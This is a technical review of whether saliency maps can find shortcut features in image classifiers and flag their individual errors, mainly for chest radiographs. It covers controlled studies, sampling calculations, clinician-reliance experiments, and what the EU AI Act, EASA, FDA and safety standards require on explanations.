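Achara and colleagues mostly used Grad-CAM maps. They tested networks that predicted hair colour from photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs from chest radiographs, and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They made the training data heavily unbalanced by sex. In the faces and radiographs, two of the four combinations of label and sex had 4,975 images each and the other two had 25 each. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they balanced the training data, the values fell towards zero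 for the radiographs and below zero for the faces.

A more common test, using a simple classifier to recover a person's sex from a network's internal features, would have missed this change because it worked almost equally well on the most biased face network and the balanced one. A network can encode an attribute without relying on it, so recovering the attribute does not prove that the network uses it as a shortcut.

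The researchers also suppressed the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened those it linked to the task. For a ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21 to 75 per cent, but it stayed at 21 per cent on average when the regions were shuffled. For chest radiographs, it rose only from 26 to 30 per cent with ResNet-50 and fell slightly with another network. This is convincing evidence that OSCAR can locate a shortcut in faces, but it is doubtful that it can do so in radiographs, perhaps because signs of sex are spread over much of the chest.

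The method assumes that the same region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. Its significance test, which shuffles the regions 10,000 times, also assumes that the regions are independent. But a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 has only 49 values for an image of this size, fewer than the number of regions in these tests. Neighbouring regions therefore share information, and the test probably overstates the significance.

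A ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same comparison to each image and sorts the results into recurring patterns, usually eight. An auditor can look at each pattern's typical images and their error rate. A face classifier misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one pattern, and most of these showed blond people or men.

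The patterns can also help auditors decide which images to inspect. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half. In all five datasets, which included chest radiographs, tissue samples and skin lesions, the top 20 per cent of the ranking contained well over 20 per cent of the errors. Most of the maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. But the ranking also worked with Grad-CAM.

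The patterns are a less reliable guide to where the shortcut is. The researchers covered the regions most strongly linked to the attribute and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. For a ResNet-50 trained on chest radiographs, the gap started at 41.4 points. Covering the regions chosen from each image's own map reduced it by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random regions. Covering those chosen from the map for the image's pattern reduced it by 5.9 points, about the same as the 5.7 for random regions. For tissue samples, the gap widened in both cases.

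One problem is that a region counts towards the shortcut whether the audited and attribute networks both rank it unexpectedly high or both rank it unexpectedly low. The researchers warn against treating these regions as proven causes.

### Editing the suspected feature

Once the auditor suspects a shortcut, changing that feature in the image tests the suspicion more directly than any saliency map. Ordinary image software can easily paste in or paint out a tag, but a feature such as an enlarged heart is much harder to change. A pneumonia classifier might use an enlarged heart because sicker patients tend to have several findings at once.

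Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add such findings to real chest radiographs that radiologists had reported as normal. They made six versions of each radiograph, adding one finding per version, and measured how four existing models' predictions changed for the findings they had not added. Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

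These results depend on the editor making only the intended changes. Two readers judged 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic, and the six findings appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the images meant to show them. However, the readers saw no unedited images for comparison. An unintended enlarged heart also appeared in 35 to 50 per cent of edits for most other findings, and in 92 per cent of edits for fluid in the lungs. If the editor adds a lung mass and also enlarges the heart, a model that reports an enlarged heart is correct. The researchers acknowledge that the editor may also make changes too subtle for a reader to see.

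An auditor who uses such a tool should have a radiologist check the edited images and exclude those with unintended findings. Running some images through the editor without adding a finding also helps. If the predictions still change, the model may be responding to traces of the editing process.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model with edited images. It distinguished patients with and without each finding better than a model trained only on real images. On images from another source, it did better for five of the six findings. But training on edits can replace one shortcut with another. Each edited image had only one added finding, so the new model tended to miss a second finding when one was already present.

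### How many maps to inspect

Edits can only test suspects that somebody has named, so an auditor still needs maps to look for others. The number of maps depends on how rare the shortcut is and how often reviewers notice it. Suppose a share $p$ of the images contains a visible shortcut that the map highlights, and reviewers notice it in a share $d$ of those cases. The chance of missing it in $n$ randomly chosen maps is $(1-pd)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once, the auditor needs:

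$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-pd)}$$

If the shortcut appears in 1 per cent of images and reviewers never miss it, this gives 299 maps, or 598 if they notice it in only half the cases.

| Share of images with the shortcut | Maps needed if reviewers notice every case | Maps needed if reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

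If a shortcut shows in 1 per cent of images, a supplier's folder of forty maps has only a 33 per cent chance of including an example, even if the supplier chose the images at random. If reviewers notice the shortcut in half the maps that show it, the chance of finding it falls to 18 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so forty radiographs of one patient do not count as forty images. It also assumes that reviewers can notice the shortcut. If the network relies on background blur and nobody can recognize that from a heatmap, $d$ is zero and reviewers will not find the shortcut however many maps they examine.

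Auditors can check fewer maps by sampling mainly from the images that the classifier labels as pneumonia. If a tag pushes the classifier towards that label, most tagged images will receive it. Suppose they all do, and that the classifier gives the label to one image in ten overall. Sampling only from the images with this label then raises the share with the tag from 1 to 10 per cent and cuts the number of maps needed from 299 to 29. Some of the sample should still come from the other classes, because a different shortcut might cause the classifier to miss pneumonia.

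A search could proceed as follows:

1. Test the named suspects with edits. Add each one to images that the classifier assigns to another class, and count how many switch. If none of 299 randomly chosen images switches, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.
2. Choose the number of maps from the rarest shortcut that would matter. If a shortcut might exist at only one hospital or on one scanner, apply that number to each hospital or scanner separately.
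3. Select the images at random before anyone sees their maps, and draw the maps for the predicted class.
4. Measure how often reviewers notice a shortcut by mixing in maps from a network with a planted one. Twenty such maps are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers notice ten of them, the true rate could still be as low as 27 per cent, which would require about 1,100 maps for a shortcut in 1 per cent of images.
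5. If the images are roughly aligned, average the maps for each class and hospital, and look for bright areas that have no medical explanation.
6. Treat every suspicious highlight as a new suspect. Collect images that contain the feature, remove it and record how the predictions change. Make a similar edit elsewhere in the same images for comparison.

Suppose reviewers see a tag highlighted in three saliency maps, and the auditor finds 50 tagged radiographs that the classifier labels as pneumonia. If painting out the tag changes 30 of these predictions, and painting out a patch of the same size in the opposite corner changes only one, the classifier relies on the tag. If each edit changes only one prediction, the highlight was probably a false alarm, like those from the normal networks in the planted-tag experiment.

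## Judging single predictions by their maps

An auditor looking for a shortcut compares many maps to judge one model, but a clinician using the classifier may hope to tell from a single map whether a prediction is wrong. A supplier might also propose an automatic monitor that warns the user when a map looks misplaced. Both uses work only if wrong predictions tend to have misplaced maps. A handful of published examples can't show how often this happens, even if they make it seem obvious. For example, *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, which classifies bone tumours on radiographs, presents a few Grad-CAM maps as representative. They highlight diagnostically relevant areas where the classifier was right and miss them where it was wrong.

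### Comparisons with radiologists

Earlier benchmarks tested whether maps highlight what radiologists look at. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora et al., 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists reading chest radiographs. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

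*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, on ten kinds of finding. One group of radiologists outlined each finding. A separate group marked the most representative point of each finding, to show how well people do at the same task. A point counts as a hit if it falls inside the outline. For a saliency map, the point is the brightest pixel.

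Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent below the radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9 per cent, and the maps generally did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings. The network was very good at recognizing support devices, yet the map's peak fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. Saporta and colleagues point out that a low hit rate can come from the model, the mapping method or both, and that the comparison cannot show which.

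These hit rates cover only findings that the network correctly reported, so they do not show whether the maps look different when it is wrong. Saporta and colleagues also found that maps overlapped the outlines more when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285. They suggest that maps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. However, the calculation included false positives, which have no outline to overlap, so some of the correlation may reflect only that confident predictions are more often right.

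### A test at three sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues directly tested whether maps reveal errors. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, each network predicted the presence or absence of up to twelve findings, making 303,768 predictions per network.

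Depending on the network and site, between 47 and 66 per cent of flags (decisions that a finding is present) were wrong, so there were many errors to detect. The maps again located findings less well than radiologists did. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121's maps and 0.381 for ViT-B/16's, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

A monitor has no radiologist's outline to compare the map with, so the researchers used a measure that needs only the map and the radiograph. A segmentation program finds the lungs and heart, and a margin around them completes the chest region. Anatomical enrichment is then:

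$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total brightness inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the map's brightness, the enrichment is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A uniformly bright map always scores 1. Dividing by the area share is necessary because hospitals frame radiographs differently. Without it, a uniform map would score 0.6 on this image and 0.8 on one cropped more tightly around the chest.

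On average, the region contained 96 to 99 per cent of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, so a map centred on a real finding should score well. Enrichment doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right part of the lung, which a radiologist could often judge. The study therefore tests an automatic monitor more directly than it tests a human reader.

### Whether wrong flags had less plausible maps

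One of three hypotheses that Chapagai and colleagues specified before their analysis was that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. This held for DenseNet-121 on five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and no finding's maps became more concentrated. ViT-B/16's maps shifted in both directions. A change in a hospital's typical maps could thus alert a supplier that the images differ in some way, but it does not show whether the predictions have become less reliable.

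The researchers also expected correct flags to have higher enrichment than wrong ones. They tested this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For comparison, they also calculated the AUC for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold.

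| Network and score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| ViT-B/16, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

Enrichment was at or near chance everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there confidence did better. Nearly all of DenseNet-121's maps concentrated on the chest, whether the flag was right or wrong. At every site, fewer than 3 per cent of its flags had an enrichment below 1. A monitor that warned only about those flags would have caught at most about 6 per cent of the wrong flags, even if every warning had been correct.

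The maps were sensitive to the model but still could not identify errors. When the researchers randomized the final layer, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for ViT-B/16, so both networks' maps passed the randomization test.

The result doesn't depend entirely on Grad-CAM. The researchers repeated the test with LIME and SHAP (estimated using expected gradients) on up to 500 radiographs per site. For DenseNet-121, enrichment from both methods was again at or below chance at NIH and above it in Hanoi. For ViT-B/16, enrichment stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. The repeat test matters most for ViT-B/16, because its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with the LIME and SHAP maps.

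### Combining maps with confidence

The remaining hypothesis was that enrichment, though a weak signal on its own, would improve an error detector based on confidence. The researchers built a detector from the network's confidence and the stability of its output when they mirrored the radiograph. They fitted it with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then tested both versions on the other half and at the new hospitals.

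| Change in AUC from adding enrichment | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | +0.0022 | −0.0087 | −0.0233 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.0002 | +0.0048 | +0.0017 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. Enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence among flags, so redundancy between the two does not explain the result. Enrichment had little to do with whether a flag was correct.

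For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector clearly worse. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi labels, it treated concentration as a sign that a flag was correct, but the AUC rose by only 0.0091, with a confidence interval that included zero.

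Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. At NIH, DenseNet-121's flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, compared with 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung. If a hospital's heart flags were mostly wrong and its infiltration flags mostly right, high enrichment would go with errors there. At a hospital with the opposite pattern, it would go with correct flags. Both could happen even if enrichment were unrelated to correctness within each finding. The data fit this explanation. When the researchers looked at each finding and site separately, DenseNet-121's enrichment distinguished correct flags from wrong ones better than chance in only 3 of 20 cases, whereas confidence did so in 14.

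Enrichment was more informative about findings that the network missed. In those cases, DenseNet-121's maps were more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. Using this concentration as a warning of a missed finding gives an AUC of 0.649 at NIH, 0.700 at Stanford and 0.779 in Hanoi. The missed findings are mostly near misses, where the network detected evidence for the disease but not enough to reach the threshold. The network's confidence already captures most of this information, with AUCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. Adding enrichment to confidence raised the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four tests at the new hospitals, but only after the researchers refitted the detector with local labels.

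Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false positives at NIH may be real findings that the labels omit. Panels of radiologists labelled the images from the other sites, but some findings there were rare. The refitted detectors and the analyses of separate findings were not part of the original plan. Enrichment is only one way to summarize a map, and others, such as disagreement between mapping methods, might work better. No clinicians took part, so the study cannot show how they would use the maps.

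### How a well-placed map can accompany a wrong answer

A map shows which regions of an image contributed to a prediction, but wrong predictions often rely on the right region and misclassify what is there. Suppose one channel responds to cloudy patches in the lung, and the network gives it a weight of 2 for pneumonia. One patient has pneumonia, and another has bleeding in the lung that looks equally cloudy. The channel's activation is 3 at the same position in both radiographs, so that position contributes 6 in both. The network predicts pneumonia for both patients and the maps are identical, but only the first prediction is right. To tell the patients apart, the network would need a feature that distinguishes blood from infection, and the map cannot show that this feature is missing.

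A high score also doesn't make the map more reassuring, because under global average pooling the raw map only breaks that score down by location. Chapagai and colleagues note that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence is in the chest, as it is for a true positive.

A prediction can be correct even when its map highlights the wrong region. For example, a network might flag pneumonia because of a hospital tag when the patient does have pneumonia. A monitor that treated the map as a sign of error would be wrong about this patient, even though the same map would help an auditor find the shortcut. A map's usefulness for finding defects in a model is therefore weak evidence of how well it identifies individual errors.

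### Clinicians and biased models

Some maps do look wrong, and a clinician could in principle notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study that tested this in favourable conditions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to review cases of patients in hospital with respiratory failure and decide whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased ones, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

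According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 did not. Their accuracy without any AI was 73 per cent. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the points lost to the biased models, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the defect to be obvious, with maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. One map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The participants were not radiologists and answered an online survey, so specialists at work might notice more. The result is still consistent with the study of deployment recommendations, in which saliency maps did not lead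 people to clearly reject defective models.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but correctly classified only 12 of the 21 arm and hand examinations in the study. They showed 40 radiographers and 54 students a Grad-CAM map first and then the model's diagnosis with its confidence, and asked each time whether they wanted to change their answer. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong and a warning was needed. The study is modest evidence about any one group because each participant saw only three examinations and some were recruited through social media.

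Results outside radiography are similar. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations made people slightly better at following the AI only when it was right, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The AI's predictions improved their accuracy, but there was no statistical evidence that adding heatmaps, written explanations or predicted probabilities improved it further. Even with the probabilities, people recovered from only 37.5 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, so showing users the AI's confidence instead of a map may not be enough.

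### Studies in which maps helped

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from two randomized experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards. In the other, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest radiographs. All participants saw the AI's score, and one of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists, and both gains were statistically significant.

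These experiments had realistic tasks and trained participants, which many others lack, but the AI made few mistakes. Its published accuracy and detection rates imply about five errors among the 200 boards and five among the 50 radiographs. The overall gains therefore do not establish that heatmaps helped people overrule the AI. The maps may have helped mainly by directing attention to small, easily overlooked defects. The factory's heatmaps were designed to do this by highlighting deviations from a faultless product. A Grad-CAM map explains a class score and may not locate a defect as well.

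Studies in other medical fields are mixed:

| Source | Participants | AI alone | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The dermatologists' gain was statistically significant, although 20 of them did worse with explanations and 22 did no better. An earlier experiment with the same general approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations. The neurosurgeons' small gain from reading brain scans with SmoothGrad maps was not significant. The review that reports their results rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

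Weaker study designs can produce larger gains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they had already read the same 912 images without the maps, so some of the improvement may come from seeing each image twice. A supplier can avoid this problem by randomly assigning readers to work with or without the maps, and should report accuracy separately for cases where the classifier was wrong.

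### What a monitor should use

Chapagai and colleagues recommend basing a monitor on the model's confidence. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced the share that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the share fell from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3 per cent. Confidence is still a modest safeguard, since more than two in five of the retained flags were wrong, and discarding flags can also mean missing real disease.

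At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with fluid in the lung tissue above most of those without it, but the decision threshold from NIH was far too high. The network detected 0.8 per cent of patients with the condition, compared with 42.4 per cent at NIH. Warnings based on its flags could not reveal this, because it hardly ever flagged anyone. A hospital should therefore start by resetting the thresholds on a labelled sample of its own radiographs before it relies on the classifier.

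Other signals may catch errors that confidence misses. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a network's features can change without changing its highest class probability. Their detector, CANARY, takes the features just before the final layer, removes the main patterns of variation, and measures how far the remainder lies from that of similar examples in the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the probability. Shin and Kim also found that many other feature-based detectors add little, because the probability already reflects what they measure.

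Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, estimate whether a prediction is reliable by ranking how strongly the image activates concepts that people can name and that are associated with each class. These concepts give the user a reason for the warning, as a saliency map is meant to do. The method reduced the false positive rate by 3.7 per cent on ImageNet and by 9 per cent on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. Neither result shows that these detectors would work on a particular hospital's radiographs, and Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which no confidence score consistently beat simple baselines.

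A supplier that wants to use maps as warnings should therefore test them against confidence on labelled cases from the hospital in question, both overall and for each finding. At Stanford, 480 flags from DenseNet-121, 226 of them wrong, were enough to rule out an overall gain in AUC above 0.0044. Testing individual findings would take more cases, because most of the study's estimates for them had confidence intervals about 0.2 wide.

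## Establishing what regulators and standards ask for

The EU AI Act, European guidance on aviation software, US rules for medical devices and the main functional-safety standards don't require saliency maps, although a supplier may cite regulation as its reason for including them. Several of these texts do call for explanations, but for different people and at different stages.

A developer needs explanations to find faults before release. A certifier, such as an aviation authority, needs grounds for approving the system. An operator, such as a radiologist or a pilot, has to interpret individual outputs, and a person affected by a decision may want to know how it was made. An explanation that serves one of these readers may be useless to another. The supplier's folder of forty maps does not help a radiologist read the next patient's film, and a certifier can learn little from the heatmap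 on the radiologist's screen about how the classifier behaves in other cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics and recruitment. Annex I lists existing product laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or safety component that needs third-party assessment under one of those laws. Software that diagnoses disease from radiographs usually falls under Annex I through medical device law.

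The EU AI Act gives its most explicit protection to the people and organizations that use high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much.

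Neither article names a method. A supplier could offer heatmaps as an interpretation tool, but it would still have to deal with over-reliance. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models, so a supplier that relies on heatmaps for human oversight should show that users catch the classifier's mistakes when using them.

Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it (current wording reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Notified bodies are organizations that a member state designates to assess products. The documentation's minimum contents include the system's general logic, main design choices and test results, but not explanations of individual predictions.

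Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision the right to ask the organization that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose radiograph a medical device misread would usually not have it. A heatmap would be a poor explanation anyway, because it doesn't show how much weight the hospital gave to the prediction or what else the hospital considered.

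### Application dates and missing standards

Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left Articles 13 and 14 unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that define high-risk systems were, so its effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

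A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a classifier model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. The recitals do not specify whether retraining a network on new radiographs counts as a significant change, so an auditor should ask the supplier how it has interpreted the rule.

The legislators postponed the requirements partly because standards were late. Under EU product law, a product that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a harmonized standard for interpreting outputs, a supplier cannot show that its saliency maps have passed an agreed test. The Commission must also publish guidelines for products under Annex I by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws already give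 equivalent protection, which may reduce what the AI Act adds for some products.

In the meantime, a hospital that wants explanations from a supplier should specify them in the contract. "Compliant with Article 13" is too vague an audit criterion because it leaves open who must be able to interpret which outputs, and how the supplier will show that they can.

### Aviation

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take them into account when it adopts aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now preparing those rules and published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general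 framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA has also been developing more detailed guidance since 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, gives explanations two roles (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). Explanations serve developers and certifiers in learning assurance, the process of showing that developers managed the data, training and testing properly. They also serve operators in human-machine interaction.

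In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA treats explanations for developers as supporting evidence. Applicants should test the trained model against its requirements, in adverse conditions (such as snow or fog for a camera system), and on inputs that are outside the intended range or designed to cause errors. A further review checks that the data and learning steps were complete. EASA says explanations reinforce the case that the model has no unintended function. A shortcut is one such function, so saliency maps could contribute evidence, but they could not replace the tests.

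The guidance leaves the choice of explanation method to the applicant. An applicant that buys a ready-made model can rely on the explanations in the model's documentation and needs other means only if these are insufficient. It could therefore rely on the vendor's own saliency maps, which makes it important to test them.

Issue 02 asks applicants to revisit the explanation methods when they move an approved model to a new setting, such as a second airport. This would also be sensible when a classifier moves to a new hospital, where the images may contain different tags and the old maps may provide little information about the new site.

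Issue 02 also describes how engineers prepare a trained network for deployment. They freeze it by turning its weights into constants and removing the parts used to compute gradients, and may then convert it to another format or simplify its arithmetic. The resulting program may be unable to produce a Grad-CAM map, in which case the supplier has to produce the maps from the training version instead of the deployed one. EASA expects applicants to test the converted model and explain any differences in performance. An auditor should ask for these results and compare the two versions' class scores for every image in the folder.

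In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information that users, organizations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. EASA adds that the level of explanation should suit the risk and the setting. A clear statement that a runway detector's training data included no snow would count as explanation under this definition, and might be more useful to a pilot than a heatmap.

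The same paper distinguishes AI tools whose outputs someone fully verifies from tools whose outputs people rely on without full verification. Tools in the second group should be qualified, which means formally showing that they are fit for the task, to a level that matches the risk. Saliency-mapping software is not necessarily an AI tool in EASA's sense, but the same principle applies. An undetected bug in the mapping code may only waste some time if the maps just suggest where to test, but it could hide a dangerous fault if the supplier uses the maps to justify skipping a test.

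EASA's guidance is also moving towards systems that leave operators less to do. In June 2026, it released a draft of Issue 03 for comment (EASA, 2026), which covers advanced automation where the user may be remote or absent. Explanations for these systems would mainly help developers, certifiers and accident investigators, because there may be no operator there to read them and prevent an accident.

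The United Kingdom has consulted on a special condition for machine learning. A special condition sets extra requirements for a feature that ordinary certification rules do not cover adequately. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework, in which explainability is one of four building blocks.

Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint group to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. A process standard specifies the steps developers should carry out and the evidence they should keep for the certifier. Following it does not establish whether a particular heatmap is faithful. If a supplier cites the standard, the auditor should check which edition the supplier used, because requirements in a draft can still change.

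### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats explanation mainly as part of informing users. In June 2024, it published voluntary principles for transparent machine-learning devices with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The qualifier "when available" allows for devices whose reasoning nobody can explain well.

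The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that, before marketing a device, manufacturers submit a description of the model and its data, results validating its performance, including in relevant patient groups, and the information that will explain to users how the device works and where its limits are. These recommendations are not legally binding. Saliency maps could be part of the information for users, but they would not replace the validation results.

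Adding heatmaps to a chest radiograph classifier does not exempt it from regulation as a medical device in the US. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but this exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images.

### Road vehicles, machinery and functional safety

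Functional-safety standards deal with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) summarize the basic procedure in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Developers identify dangerous situations, assess the risk, use prescribed methods to avoid systematic errors and show that random faults are rare enough. An independent body then checks that they have met the standard.

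A shortcut is a systematic error, since the classifier may make the same mistake whenever the tag appears. The usual methods for avoiding systematic errors suit hand-written rules and are little help in finding a shortcut. Neither standard calls for explanations of a network's predictions.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as built but fails to recognize a pedestrian. According to Fresz and colleagues, the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion when they validate or verify the model.

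Saliency maps seem suited to this recommendation, but a requirement that 95 per cent of them highlight the pedestrian would test plausibility, and a model that relied on something else could pass. A better criterion would limit how many predictions change when testers add or remove a suspected artefact. The maps could help testers decide which artefacts to try.

Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses explainability in functional safety, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument, in which explanations can be one piece of evidence.

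The EU has decided to put the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, with new rules due to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonized standards on AI, manufacturers may use relevant ones written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonized standards on AI were available under that regulation after the Omnibus passed.

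The Omnibus also clarifies that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that sorts defective silicon wafers would probably not be a safety component, but one that inspects brake parts might be, even if it used the same design and saliency-mapping method.

| Rules or guidance | Main reader of the explanation | Stage | Status | Position on saliency maps |
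|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Operator | Use | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named, but a possible interpretation tool |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Certifier | Before sale | Law, same dates | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | After a decision | Law, Annex III systems only | Not named and poorly suited |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Developer, certifier and operator | Development and use | Guidance | Applicant chooses the method |
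| FDA principles, 2024 | Mainly users and patients | Use | Voluntary | Not required |
| ISO 21448 | Developer and certifier | Validation and verification | Recommendation in a standard | Could support the analysis |
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | None | None | Standards | Not required |

### What certification experts say

In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts with experience in both AI and certification about whether explanation methods could support certification. The experts reported using explanations successfully to find errors, check a model's plausibility during development and understand their data. Other projects failed because the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or because nobody had the expertise to check what the explanations suggested. Companies often chose methods that were easy to use, even when they doubted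 the methods' reliability.

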